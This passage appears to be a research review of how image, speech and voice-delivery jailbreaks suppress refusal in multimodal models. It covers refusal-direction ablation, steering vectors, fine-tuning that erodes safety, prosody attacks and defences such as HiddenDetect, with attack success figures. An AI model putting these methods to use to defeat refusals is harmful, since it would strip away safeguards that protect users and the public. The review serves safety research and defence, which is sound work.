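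The first team moved the harmful content from the text into the image, so their classifiers could succeed only if the model had extracted that content from the image and carried it to the last token. The second team left words such as "hack" in the text, so their classifiers could use those words even if the model had ignored the image.

Besides making the wording milder, moving the harm into the image can make the harm itself unclear. Wei and colleagues point out that some harms, such as fraud or invasion of privacy, are hard to show in a picture. If a model can't tell what activity a picture shows, the picture has failed to convey the harm clearly rather than distorted the model's perception of it.

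Their own data have the opposite limitation. The harmful words are plainly visible, so almost any competent model is likely to recognise the harm. The experiment shows that an image can interfere with refusal when the harm is obvious, but not what happens when recognising the harm depends on understanding the image.

Other experiments confirm that wording has a large effect on refusals. Li and colleagues found that five of ten models refused more than 90% of openly harmful requests, whether the request came with a harmful image, a blank image or no image. When harmful images came with harmless questions, nine of the ten models refused fewer than 26% of the inputs. D'Incà and colleagues also saw refusals fall when they changed only the text that accompanied the HADES images.

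Differences in data explain only part of the dispute. Both teams tested harmful text with a blank image, where the harm remains in the words. Zou and colleagues found that the blank image shifted activations, and they describe this as a move towards "safe". Wei and colleagues found that the blank image made jailbreaks more successful, and they attribute such failures to a move from the refusal state to the jailbreak state. The disagreement here is mostly about what the direction of the shift represents. Measuring the shift along separate directions for harmfulness and refusal could resolve it.

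Openly harmful text with an added image is also a much weaker attack on newer models. On HADES, it succeeded 84.9% of the time against LLaVA-1.5-7B, 14.9% against Qwen2-VL-7B, 11.1% against Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 2.4% against Qwen3-VL-8B. The clearest evidence for blocked refusal therefore comes from older models. In the tests by D'Incà and colleagues, removing the harmful words still made Qwen3-VL refuse less. However, an automated judge rated 92% of its answers to the milder prompts as safe, so many of the requests it no longer refused did not lead to harmful answers.

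### Later and weaker refusal signals

In a third study, *HiddenDetect*, Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025) looked at where in the model the refusal signal appears. They collected words that models often use to refuse, such as "sorry", "unable" and "cannot". At each layer, they converted the last-token activation into scores for every word in the vocabulary, as the model normally does only after its final layer. They then computed the cosine similarity between these scores and a vector with a 1 for each refusal word and a 0 for every other word.

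Direct harmful requests produced a strong refusal signal, with or without a matching image. Indirectly worded jailbreaks produced a weaker signal that peaked in later layers. The peak came later still when the jailbreak included a generated image, and attacks with later peaks tended to succeed more often. Jiang and colleagues suggest that combining the picture with the text and inferring what the user wants takes extra processing, which leaves few layers to build up a refusal.

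This is a plausible compromise between the two accounts, because the harm could be hidden in the early layers and recognised too late to trigger a refusal. But a signal based on refusal words can't show when the model recognised the harm. The results for direct requests also suggest that indirect wording weakens the signal more than the presence of an image does.

Many image attacks still leave a refusal signal that is too weak to make the model refuse but strong enough to detect. HiddenDetect adds up this signal over the layers that best distinguish unsafe prompts from safe ones, and flags a prompt if the total is high. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.997 on MM-SafetyBench and 0.846 on images of written instructions for LLaVA. For Qwen-VL, the scores were 0.910 and 0.764.

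Video seems to have a similar effect. *V-DEAL* (2026) reports that harmful videos with harmless questions activated a refusal direction more than harmless text did, but usually less than openly harmful text. It attributes this weaker activation to models recognising the visual risk but not turning it into a strong enough refusal signal. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) reports that the refusal signal nearly disappeared from the late layers of Qwen3-VL-32B when attackers hid the harmful content from view.

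### Which way do images move activations?

The claim that images push activations towards "safe" seems to contradict D'Incà and colleagues, who found that image activations lean towards refusal even when the images are safe. But the two teams measured different things. Zou and colleagues measured how far an activation moves when an image replaces its caption. D'Incà and colleagues measured the activation along the refusal direction, without subtracting the activation for an equivalent text prompt.

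An invented example shows how both findings could hold. Suppose harmless text scores 2 along the refusal direction and harmful text scores 8, and a classifier trained on text puts the boundary at 5. A safe image scores 4 and an unsafe one 4.5. Both image scores are positive, so amplifying them pushes both images towards refusal. Both are also below 5, so the classifier labels both images safe. Compared with text of the same kind, the unsafe image has moved 3.5 towards "safe" and the safe image has moved 2 towards refusal.

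In this example, images pull harmful and harmless inputs towards each other. That could also explain why a blank image made LLaVA-1.5-7B comply with more harmful requests, while in *The Uncontrolled Variable* it made Qwen3-VL-8B refuse more harmless ones. But these are different models, and three others did not refuse more harmless requests, so the direction of the effect may just depend on the model. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* interprets the image shift in all five of its models as a move from refusal towards compliance.

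In LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, some information about harm seems to be missing from the last token, or at least hard for a linear classifier to find. Zou and colleagues' classifier reached only about 65% accuracy even when trained on images. An effect common to all images can't explain this low accuracy. It would mislead a classifier trained on captions, because the boundary would be in the wrong place, but a classifier trained on images could learn a new boundary. More of the information may reach the last token in the newer models that D'Incà and colleagues tested, where subtracting the average effect of an image made safe and unsafe images easier to separate along the text refusal direction.

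## Does harmful speech use the same refusal direction as text?

In Qwen2.5-Omni, harmful speech largely uses the same refusal direction as text. Removing a direction fitted on typed requests weakens refusal of speech about as much as removing one fitted on speech. Evidence from other models is more limited, and most of it comes from plain requests in a synthetic voice, not from speech jailbreaks. Speech allows a cleaner comparison with text than images do, because a recording can contain exactly the same words as a typed request.

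### Measuring refusal at the first word

Foo and Lee took 588 harmful prompts in 14 categories from three text safety benchmarks. They paired each one with a harmless prompt on the same subject. For example, they paired a request to write malware with a question about how incident responders contain it. They then used a text-to-speech program to convert all the prompts to speech in one voice.

Their main measure is the refusal margin. Before a model writes a word, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit, and tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next. Let R be a set of tokens that often open a refusal, such as "I'm", "Sorry" and "Unfortunately", and let C be a set that often opens a compliant answer, such as "Sure", "Here" and "Certainly". If z(t) is the logit of token t at the start of the answer to prompt x, the refusal margin is

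G(x) = log Σ e^z(t) over R − log Σ e^z(t) over C

Probabilities are proportional to e^z, so the margin G is the logarithm of the ratio of the refusal openers' probability to the compliant openers' probability. At a margin of 0, the two sets are equally likely. Qwen2.5-Omni's average margin on harmful speech was 6.85, a margin at which refusal openers are about 940 times as likely as compliant ones.

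Foo and Lee fitted a difference-in-means direction at the last prompt token for each layer and ablated it at every token. Unlike Arditi and colleagues, they ablated one layer at a time to find out which layers matter. They also rescaled each activation to its original length, so that shrinking the vector couldn't cause the effect. The main test used 238 pairs from four categories left out of the fitting (drugs, cyber offences, biology and chemistry, and fraud), so a direction that only captured the topics it was fitted on would have failed.

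### Refusal depends on the backbone

The table gives the change in Qwen2.5-Omni's margin on harmful speech after ablation at different places. Random directions changed it by at most 0.02.

| Where the direction was removed | Change in refusal margin |
|---|---|
| Projector | −0.013 |
| Layer 8 | −0.10 |
| Layer 14 | −2.51 |
| Layer 16 | −7.10 |
| Layer 17 | −9.19 |
| Layer 20 | −5.43 |

Ablation at layer 16 lowered the average margin from 6.85 to −0.25, which made the two kinds of opening about equally likely. The effect was still about half its maximum at layer 26 of 28. At the projector, removing 16 directions together lowered the margin by only 0.14.

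The audio pathway still matters. When Foo and Lee replaced the encoder's output with zeros, the margin on 16 clips fell by 4.7, as expected if the model no longer receives the request. The directions they tested at the projector came from averages over each whole clip, so they could have missed information about harm that occurs at particular moments or is spread over many directions. Removing a direction inside the encoder also had no effect, but that result means little because only 2% to 3% of the removed component would have survived the encoder's final steps.

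The table also doesn't show where the model computes refusal. The fitted direction separated harmful from harmless speech almost perfectly at every backbone layer they tested, including layer 8, where removing it had about one seventieth of the effect it had at layer 16. A classifier can therefore find information about harm at a layer where removing that information has little effect, which is a reason for caution about the image studies that relied on classifiers.

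Layer 8 may still contribute, since later layers may compensate when only one early layer's direction is removed. When Foo and Lee removed the directions at layers 8 to 15 together, the margin fell by 6.01. But layer 15 has a large effect by itself, so this test can't show whether preventing compensation contributed to the drop.

### Exchanging text and speech directions

Foo and Lee fitted the text direction for their transfer test by giving the backbone the same prompts in typed form, bypassing the encoder and projector. The text direction had 0.99 times the speech direction's effect on speech, while the speech direction had 0.73 times the text direction's effect on text. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.76.

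Both figures are higher than the cosine similarity alone would suggest. Suppose the margin in each modality depended only on that modality's own direction, and activations had no other relevant component. Removing the other modality's direction would produce c² of the full effect, where c is the cosine similarity between the two directions. With c at 0.76, that is 0.58. Real activations are more complicated, but by this rough standard the two directions share more of what controls refusal than of everything else. The speech direction may also contain something specific to synthetic speech, which would explain why it works less well on text.

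The text and speech prompts had identical wording, so the directions could have matched because both responded to the same words. To check this, Foo and Lee fitted a speech direction on 541 pairs and tested it on 47 spoken paraphrases of other harmful prompts, keeping only paraphrases that shared few words with the originals. Ablating the direction had 0.75 times as much effect on the paraphrases as on the original recordings, so shared wording can't account for the whole effect.

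The model might still turn speech into something like an internal transcript and then refuse it as it would refuse text. Speech and text would then share a refusal mechanism that responds to words. An attack that works through tone of voice could affect refusal before the transcript forms or separately from it, and tests that use recordings in a single neutral voice can't detect this.

### Harmful content or the form of the request?

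The harmful prompts in this experiment were ordinary commands, while the harmless ones came from a fixed set of templates, so the fitted direction could partly represent that difference in form. Foo and Lee refitted it using natural harmless prompts from XSTest, a collection of safe questions that resemble unsafe ones. The effect at layer 16 shrank from −7.10 to −1.79. In magnitude, this is below their threshold of 3.55 for marking a layer as important, but still much larger than the −0.03 at layer 8.

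Some of the drop may come from XSTest itself. Its questions are meant to sound unsafe, so they may also activate the refusal direction, and subtracting their mean would remove part of the refusal signal. Results with two other synthetic voices support this, since ablation lowered the margin on XSTest's safe questions by 2.86 and 2.93, compared with 6.75 and 7.58 on its unsafe ones.

In another control, Foo and Lee fitted directions on the difference between two groups of harmless prompts, so these directions should have nothing to do with harm. Across eight splits, ablating them changed the margin by 0.47 on average, but by 1.89 in the most extreme case, slightly more than ablating the refitted direction did. They call this check ambiguous and describe their direction as linked to refusal rather than specific to harmfulness. The transfer figures come from the original templates, so part of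 what transfers may be the form of the request.

### From the first word to the full answer

Foo and Lee repeated the ablation on four other speech models. They tested three of them, Voxtral, Ultravox and DeSTA2.5, on held-out categories in the same way as Qwen2.5-Omni. The last column is the share of the model's original refusals that ablation turned into harmful answers.

| Model | Harmful speech refused before ablation | Margin before ablation | Change in margin | Refusals turned harmful |
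|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 100% | 6.85 | −7.10 | 75% |
| Voxtral | 60% | 4.08 | −5.56 | 49% |
| Ultravox | 83% | 13.12 | −7.69 | 10% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 87% | 8.18 | −6.03 | 0% |

In every model, the largest effects were in the middle or late layers of the backbone, not where audio enters it. The models use three different families of backbone, so this pattern is not unique to Qwen.

The effect on answers was far less consistent. One reason may be that both models would still favour refusal, since subtracting the changes from the starting margins leaves about 5.4 for Ultravox and 2.2 for DeSTA2.5. Foo and Lee warn that these figures come from separate runs, so the subtraction is only a guide. The remaining margins also can't be the whole explanation, because Ultravox gave more harmful answers than DeSTA2.5 despite having the larger margin.

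The margin is least reliable after ablation, when it matters most. In Qwen2.5-Omni, its sign matched a judge's reading of the full answer 97% of the time when the margin was above 3 or below −3. After ablation, margins were close to 0 and agreement fell to 70%.

DeSTA2.5's refusals may be responses to text, because the model receives a transcript, so it may not be the best case for inheritance even though its builders kept the text backbone frozen. The fifth model, Audio Flamingo 3, refused only 68% of harmful requests, and Foo and Lee had to fit and test its direction on the same prompts. Ablating that direction turned 24% of its refusals into harmful answers. All the recordings were synthetic. Three further synthetic voices gave the same contrast between layer 16 and the projector in Qwen2.5-Omni, but nobody has repeated the test with human speakers.

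### Why did steering with speech directions fail?

One earlier study seems to contradict these results. In *SARSteer*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) conclude that steering speech activations is not a feasible way to make a model safer. They computed steering vectors for Qwen2-Audio and another speech model, Kimi-Audio, from 100 pairs of harmful and harmless spoken questions. Adding the vectors made both models give more harmful answers.

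Part of this result is what we would expect from a working refusal direction. One of their vectors was the mean activation for harmless speech minus the mean for harmful speech. This reverses the subtraction Arditi and colleagues use to find the refusal direction, so adding the vector should weaken refusal. On spoken versions of one benchmark, adding it raised the attack success rate from 51.6% to 84.0% in Qwen2-Audio and from 15.6% to 72.4% in Kimi-Audio.

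Their other vector was the mean for harmful requests that the model refused minus the mean for those it answered. It should have promoted refusal, but attack success rose to 90.8% in Qwen2-Audio and 30.7% in Kimi-Audio. The cause is unclear. Kimi-Audio answered few of the harmful requests, so its mean for answered requests may have been noisy, but noise is a less likely explanation for Qwen2-Audio, which answered about half. The refused and answered requests could also have differed in topic, in which case the vector would partly reflect topic.

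Lin and colleagues attribute both failures to how early harmful and harmless speech separate. In their plots, harmful and harmless text overlap in early layers and separate later, while harmful and harmless speech are apart from the start. They argue that this leaves no path between the two speech groups. The plots use t-SNE, which flattens activations into two dimensions and can distort the distances between groups. Foo and Lee also found near-perfect separation at every layer they tested in Qwen2.5-Omni, yet adding their speech direction to harmless recordings raised the refusal margin by 7.24, compared with −0.24 for a random direction. So early separation alone doesn't prevent steering, at least in that model.

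Lin and colleagues had more success with a vector derived from text. They kept the harmful recordings unchanged, added the sentence "I cannot assist with that" to the accompanying text, and used the resulting shift in mean activation as the vector. They then removed the ten main directions along which activations for harmless speech varied, to keep the models from refusing harmless questions. Attack success fell to 10.8% in Qwen2-Audio and 10.0% in Kimi-Audio. The average of the refusal rate on harmful questions and the answer rate on harmless ones rose from 70.2% to 80.0% in Qwen2-Audio and from 61.4% to 88.8% in Kimi-Audio.

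So a vector built from written words of refusal can make a model refuse spoken requests. However, the vector was not computed from harmful and harmless text, and it may act mainly on the wording of the answer. This result shows that speech and text share a way of producing refusals, but it doesn't show whether the model decides when to refuse in the same way for both.

### Different routes to the same refusal

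Fine-tuning offers another test, because if speech and text share the entire refusal mechanism, training that damages it through one modality should damage it for the other. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* fine-tuned Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni on harmless questions, either as recordings or as transcripts of the same recordings, and then tested the models on harmful spoken requests. The audio encoders stayed frozen, so only the backbone changed.

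Training Audio Flamingo 3 on recordings of the quarter of the questions closest in meaning to harmful ones raised its rate of harmful answers from 7.7% to 20.2%, while training it on transcripts of the same questions lowered the rate to 2.1%. The model's activation along a refusal direction at layer 26 fell from about 186 to about 34 after training on recordings, but stayed near its original level after training on transcripts.

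In Qwen2.5-Omni, both kinds of training weakened refusal of harmful spoken requests. Harmful answers rose from 0.2% to 9.4% after training on recordings and to 16.4% after training on transcripts. The refusal reading fell from about 310 to 37 after training on recordings and to 42 after training on transcripts. The paper attributes the larger rise in harmful answers to deeper suppression by text, but the readings don't support that, since the reading fell slightly less after training on transcripts. The Qwen direction also depends on the single harmful request that the original model answered, so the rates of harmful answers are better evidence than the readings.

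Speech and text may share a refusal direction despite the Audio Flamingo 3 result. They could enter the backbone in different regions and converge on one late refusal signal. Training on recordings could then break the connection from speech to that signal and leave the one from text intact. Consistent with this, a version of Audio Flamingo 3 that gave harmful answers to 24.4% of spoken requests after training gave none when a written instruction told it to refuse harmful requests. The model could still refuse spoken requests, but speech alone no longer triggered refusal reliably. *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (2026) describes a similar weakness for non-text inputs in general, finding that harmful and harmless ones are harder to separate along a refusal direction aligned with text.

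### Reading a text jailbreak aloud

All these experiments use plain harmful requests. *The Alignment Curse* instead studies when a jailbreak written as text will still work as speech. Its theorem bounds how much the success rate can change when the attack is converted to speech.

Let z be the activation after the model has processed a prompt, and let f(z) be the probability that the model gives an unsafe answer from there. Typed and spoken versions of the same jailbreaks produce two distributions of z, and the average of f over each is the attack success rate in that modality. Since f always lies between 0 and 1, the two averages can't differ by more than the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality says that this distance is at most the square root of half the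 Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the divergence of the speech distribution from the text distribution is at most δ, then

|P(unsafe | speech) − P(unsafe | text)| ≤ √(δ/2)

With δ = 0.02, the limit is √0.01, or 0.1, so a jailbreak that succeeds 80% of the time as text must succeed at least 70% of the time as speech. Once δ reaches 2, the limit is 1, and it no longer constrains the success rate for speech.

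The paper's experiments used 100 harmful behaviours and three families of text attack: persuasive rewriting, strategies found by automated search, and requests disguised as a formatted task such as code editing. A text-to-speech model converted the resulting prompts to audio. The scores below range from 0 to 1 and measure how fully the answer fulfilled the harmful request. The theorem also applies to their averages, because it holds for any quantity between 0 and 1.

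| Model and attack | Score as text | Score as speech | Estimated δ | Largest change allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, persuasion | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, automated search | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, disguised task | 0.62 | 0.36 | 3.33 | no limit |
| InteractiveOmni, persuasion | 0.83 | 0.35 | 3.40 | no limit |
| InteractiveOmni, automated search | 0.94 | 0.33 | 3.13 | no limit |
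| InteractiveOmni, disguised task | 0.68 | 0.21 | 3.37 | no limit |

The results are consistent with the limits the theorem sets. The disguised task probably became less effective because it relies on brackets, line breaks and other symbols, which a synthetic voice skips or describes in words, so the spoken prompt is not quite the same attack.

Across five models, spoken persuasion scored 0.70 on average, compared with 0.62 for the best attacks designed for audio and 0.05 for plain spoken requests. Persuasive prompts that had worked on Qwen3-Omni also worked as speech on four other models, where they scored 0.71 on average.

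The lower scores for speech don't generally mean that the models refused more. On InteractiveOmni, the score for persuasion fell from 0.83 when typed to 0.35 when spoken, but the share of answers with no refusal phrase fell only from 100% to 96%. For the disguised task on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, that share was 98% when typed and 93% when spoken. These shares overstate the attacks' success, but they suggest that the spoken versions nearly always avoided refusal and scored lower because the models understood the task less well. On whether speech and text share a refusal mechanism, the shares are stronger evidence of transfer than the scores.

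The estimates of δ are less reliable. To make them stable, the researchers reduced each activation to 15 numbers and trained a classifier to tell speech from text. Discarding dimensions can hide differences between two distributions but can't create them, so the true divergence may be well above 0.02. The theorem also assumes that z contains everything that determines the answer, but z is only one token's activation at one layer, and the model keeps drawing on earlier tokens as it writes.

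The estimate for persuasion suggests that typed and spoken persuasion produce very similar full activations. If they do, both must affect the refusal direction in nearly the same way, because the reading along any direction is calculated from the activation. But the paper doesn't measure the refusal direction. Chua and colleagues found that persuasive text can lower the harmfulness signal while leaving the refusal signal high, so the shared effect might be on harmfulness.

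### Changing the voice but not the words

*Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* tests attacks that, unlike a text jailbreak read aloud, depend on how the words are spoken and so have no counterpart in text. The researchers synthesised the same harmful requests with several kinds of delivery and played them to Qwen2-Audio. Quality checks removed recordings that a transcription program misheard, leaving 95 requests.

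The model gave harmful answers to 4 of the 95 requests when they were spoken in a neutral voice. When the same voice sounded panicked, it gave harmful answers to 38, compared with 35 for angry, 32 for fast and 28 for whispered speech. A commanding delivery, which used a different voice, succeeded on 29. Urgent or angry wording in a flat voice succeeded on only 11, so the sound mattered more than emotional language. GPT-4o was more resistant. At least one of six deliveries worked on 15 requests, while neutral speech succeeded about 2% of the time. In a small check with three human speakers, 25 of 60 panicked recordings drew harmful answers from the models tested.

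The inequality from *The Alignment Curse* gives a minimum for how far delivery must move the activations. Going from 4 successes to 38 raises the success rate by 0.36, which requires a divergence of at least 2 × 0.36², or about 0.26, between neutral and panicked speech. The paper reports that the divergence between text and speech in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B could stay below 2 when the tone or speed of the voice changed. That threshold is far too loose to rule out an effect of this size.

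In Qwen2-Audio, the refusal reading fell from +0.42 for neutral speech to −0.18 for fast speech, −0.24 for commanding speech and −0.31 for panicked speech. The size of the fall doesn't track success closely, since fast speech succeeded slightly more often than commanding speech despite a smaller fall. The readings also come from a separate set of examples, and the paper doesn't describe fitting the direction on text, so we can't conclude from them that vocal delivery suppresses the same direction as a typed jailbreak.

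The researchers also intervened on a single attention head in layer 14. Restoring its normal activity during altered speech made harmful answers less frequent, while a random replacement changed little. This resembles a test of mediation, but the paper gives no rates. The choice of head is also uncertain. The search covered 28 heads in each of 28 layers, but Lin and colleagues report that Qwen2-Audio's activations contain 4,096 numbers, which don't divide evenly among 28 heads.

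*Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* calls this analysis exploratory and lists other explanations. Emotional speech may be rare in safety training, or the model may treat a distressed speaker as someone in crisis who needs immediate help. The attacks succeeded most often on self-harm requests (10 of 15), which fits the crisis explanation, but the sample is too small to establish it.

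## Do text and image attacks move activations the same way within one model?

In a single model, text and image attacks can both lower activation along the refusal direction, but no published experiment seems to show that they do it through the same mechanism. The closest evidence compares a refusal direction found in ordinary text with the activation shift that images cause, and the two overlap only partly.

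### Harmless and jailbreak images cause similar shifts

*A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* has the widest comparison. It covers LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen2-VL-2B and Pixtral-12B, each at an early, a middle and a late layer, for 15 settings in total. The team took harmful prompts from four collections of image attacks and kept those that the model refused as text alone. They ran each prompt with no image, with a harmless image and with a jailbreak image, and measured the shift in activations that each image caused.

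The average shifts for harmless and jailbreak images pointed in almost the same direction. Their cosine similarity was 0.95 at layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B and at least 0.75 in every setting. Both shifts are calculated by subtracting the same activation, but that alone would produce a similarity of only about 0.5. Harmless images therefore cause much of the same change in these activations as jailbreak images.

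Wei and colleagues found almost no shift along their jailbreak direction for harmless inputs, which paired harmless images with harmless text. The audit paired harmless images with harmful requests, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

In the audit, position along the shared direction distinguished jailbreak images from harmless ones with an average score of only 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. Classifiers that used the whole activation averaged 0.99, and they did about as well after the team removed the shared direction. Most of the information that separates the two kinds of image must therefore lie elsewhere in the activation, though some of it may just describe what the pictures look like. These results cast doubt on the audit's conclusion that the images differ mainly in how far they push activations along the shared direction.

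### What does a similarity of 0.35 mean?

The team also computed a text refusal direction from text-only prompts that the model refused and text-only prompts that it answered. Its cosine similarity to the average shift from harmless images was positive in all 15 settings, averaging 0.35 and ranging from 0.17 to 0.65.

A positive value means that the image moves activations away from refusal. The paper doesn't state which mean the team subtracted from which to get the direction, but the direction must point towards compliance, because subtracting it during image attacks raised refusal in 13 of 15 settings and left it unchanged in the other two. The paper also describes both the direction and the image shift as running from refusal to compliance. If the direction pointed towards refusal, as Arditi and colleagues' does, a positive value would mean that images make refusal more likely.

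The overlap is modest. Squaring a cosine similarity gives the share of a vector's squared length that lies along the other vector, so a similarity of 0.35 means a share of about 12%. Across settings, the share ranges from about 3% to 42%.

It is also unclear how far 0.35 exceeds chance. The paper compares it with random vectors, whose similarities are 15 to 25 times smaller, but random vectors are too weak a baseline for real activations. In Reblitz-Richardson's matched comparisons on text models, chance alone could produce similarities of 0.4 or more, so 0.35 is unremarkable by that rough standard.

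The consistent sign is better evidence. The paper calculates that 15 positive values would occur by chance about 3 times in 100,000. This calculation assumes the settings are independent, but three layers of the same model are not. If only the five models count as independent, five positive values would occur by chance 1 time in 32.

This comparison also involves no jailbreaks, only ordinary text prompts and harmless images. Jailbreak images shift activations much as harmless images do, but that doesn't by itself guarantee that their shift also overlaps with the text direction. If one vector has a cosine similarity of 0.35 to a second, and the second has a similarity of 0.75 to a third, the first and third could have any similarity from −0.36 to 0.88. If the second figure is 0.95 instead, the range narrows to between 0.04 and 0.63.

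### Using a text direction against image attacks

The audit's interventions are more informative than its similarity measurements. The team subtracted several directions from the model's activations during image attacks, using the same step length for each. These included the text direction, the average shift from harmless images, and an attack-specific shift, which is the average for jailbreak images minus the average for harmless ones. The paper presents the attack-specific shift as a version of ShiftDC, although ShiftDC itself works from captions. The team also tried a random direction and a written instruction to ignore the image. The table gives the percentage of attacks that each model refused, at the latest layer tested.

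| Model | No defence | Random direction | Text direction | Harmless-image shift | Attack-specific shift | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 18.5 | 15.4 | 33.8 | 52.3 | 70.8 | 16.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 21.5 | 24.6 | 47.7 | 36.9 | 76.9 | 15.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.3 | 27.7 | 44.6 | 64.6 | 50.8 | 70.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 20.8 | 22.9 | 52.1 | 43.8 | 89.6 | 33.3 |
| Pixtral-12B | 21.3 | 23.4 | 68.1 | 74.5 | 53.2 | 17.0 |

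Subtracting the text direction raised refusal by 12 to 47 percentage points in these five settings, while the random direction changed it by less than 5 points. Across all 15 settings, the text direction, which was found without any images, raised refusal by an average of 17 points, about three quarters of the 22-point gain from the harmless-image shift. This is good evidence that refusal during an image attack can depend on something the model also uses for text. However, at layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the text direction had no effect on refusal, while the harmless-image shift raised it by 19 points.

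The experiment shows that the text direction can cause refusal during an image attack, but the steps were too large to show that the attack had succeeded by suppressing that direction. Each step was as long as the whole shift that a harmless image caused for that prompt. The average similarity was 0.35, so such an image moves the activation along the text direction by only about a third of that length, or less. Subtracting the full length pushes the activation well past where it would have been without the image.

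The audit's main result has a milder version of the same problem. LLaVA-1.5-7B's refusal rate rose from 0.159 to 0.619 when the team subtracted the harmless-image shift at layer 16. The shift for a single prompt had an average similarity of 0.68 to the shared direction, so subtracting a full-length step removes more than a harmless image adds. The excess would be smaller for jailbreak images, which cause larger shifts in this setting.

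The figure of 0.619 also looks unstable, because two other runs in the same setting gave 0.349 and 0.325. The paper attributes the 0.349 to a test set that included some of the prompts used to compute the direction, but that overlap should normally make a method look better. The run that gave 0.325 also varied the size of the step. Refusal kept rising, to 0.725 when the step was twice as long, although the paper describes the gain as levelling off. If the subtraction only undid the effect of the image, it should have stopped helping once that effect was gone.

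The measured effect depends even more on how refusals are counted. When the team looked for set phrases at the start of the answer, subtracting the harmless-image shift raised the refusal rate by an average of 0.41 across the 15 settings in the main test. The average gain was only 0.08 when a language model judged the answers.

Before the intervention, the judge already classed 81% to 95% of the answers to jailbreak images as refusals, which left little room for an increase. The phrase count classed only 11% to 32% as refusals, and the two methods agreed on just 43% of answers. By either measure, the harmless-image shift beat a random direction in 13 of the 15 settings, so the effect depends on the direction. But if the judge's labels are right, most of these attacks had failed before the team intervened, and the phrase count mostly measured how the answers began.

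No defence worked best in every model. At the latest layer, the attack-specific shift worked best in three models and the harmless-image shift worked best in Pixtral. In Qwen2.5-VL, the written instruction worked better than every change to the activations, but it slightly lowered refusal in both LLaVA models. A correction that works in one model may therefore be a poor choice for another. These differences between models don't rule out a shared mechanism for text and images within each model.

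The defences lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about images by at most about 4 percentage points in any setting. But the figures for the text direction are somewhat suspect, because they exactly match those for the harmless-image shift in all 30 tests (15 settings, each with two sets of questions), which would be unlikely for two different directions.

### Text and image attacks in the same model

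Two papers on attacks come closer to answering the question because they measure the effects of changing the text and changing the image in the same models. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* reports that the refusal signal in the late layers of Qwen3-VL-32B was strongest for harmful text, moderate for harmful images, and low for substitution attacks in either modality. *Misaligned Roles, Misplaced Images* (Shayegani, Shahariar and colleagues, 2025) reports that changing the roles and changing the image's position each shifted activations away from refusal in Qwen2-VL-7B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Phi-3.5-vision.

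These results make it plausible that text and image attacks have a shared effect on refusal. They are weaker evidence that the attacks share a mechanism, because both papers compare each attack with the refusal direction, but neither reports restoring that direction to see whether refusal returns. The refusal signal could also be low for different reasons, with one attack hiding the harm from the model and the other blocking refusal itself.

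### Equal suppression can have different causes

Suppose an activation has three numbers, and the first is the refusal signal. A text attack shifts the activation by (−2, 3, 0) and an image attack shifts it by (−2, 0, 3). Both lower the refusal signal by 2. Each shift has length √13 and their dot product is 4, so their cosine similarity is 4/13, or about 0.31.

Each of these shifts also has a cosine similarity of 0.55 to the direction that points away from refusal. A study that reported only this figure would make the two attacks look identical. But a shift of (−2, −3, 0) would also score 0.55, even though its similarity to the text attack is −0.38. Two attacks that lower refusal equally may therefore differ in other ways.

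The second number might track whether the model represents the conversation as fiction, and the third how much it focuses on describing a picture. Adding 2 to the first number would restore the refusal signal in both cases, so a single defence might stop both attacks. The remaining shifts would be (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3), which are at right angles, so a detector trained on the fictional framing of the text attack could miss the image attack completely.

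Conversely, two shifts can be very similar overall but have opposite effects on refusal. The shifts (−2, 9, 0) and (2, 9, 0) have a cosine similarity of 0.91, but the first lowers the refusal signal and the second raises it. The audit's similarity of 0.95 between the shifts from harmless and jailbreak images therefore calls for caution, because those shifts could still differ in the small part that decides whether the model refuses.

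The size of a shift matters as well as its direction. Shayegani and colleagues found that the shift from a more successful attack could have a slightly lower cosine similarity to the direction away from refusal but still move activations further along it. A fair comparison of two attacks therefore needs to measure how far each moves activations along the refusal direction and how similar the rest of their shifts are, then test which part changes the model's behaviour.

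### Do image attacks transfer between models?

Researchers have spent more effort studying whether an image optimised against one model also works on others, and the evidence is mixed.

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested more than 40 open models. Their optimised images always worked on the models they were made for but had little or no effect on others, even when they optimised one image against eight models at once. Sharing a vision encoder or a language backbone didn't help. The images transferred only between models that were almost the same, such as two versions trained from the same starting point on slightly different data, and even then the transfer was usually partial. On a scale of how harmful and useful the answers were, answers to one image scored about 87.5% on its original model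 and 40% to 60% on three close relatives, compared with about 15% for an unoptimised image.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for the contrast with text jailbreaks, which often do transfer. Suppose a network represents an input x internally as φ(x) and outputs w · φ(x). A second network can give the same output for every input while storing the information along different axes, so any input that fools the first network also fools the second. But if an attacker adds a disturbance δ directly to the representation, the first network's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ), where Q is the matrix that relates the two sets of axes.

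For example, suppose a representation consists of two numbers, and the first network outputs the first number while the second network outputs the second. Adding (3, 0) to the representation changes the first network's output by 3 and leaves the second's unchanged. If Q is a random rotation in a space of H dimensions, the change in the second network's output is on average about √(2/(πH)) times as large as the change in the first's. With 5,120 dimensions, that is about 1%.

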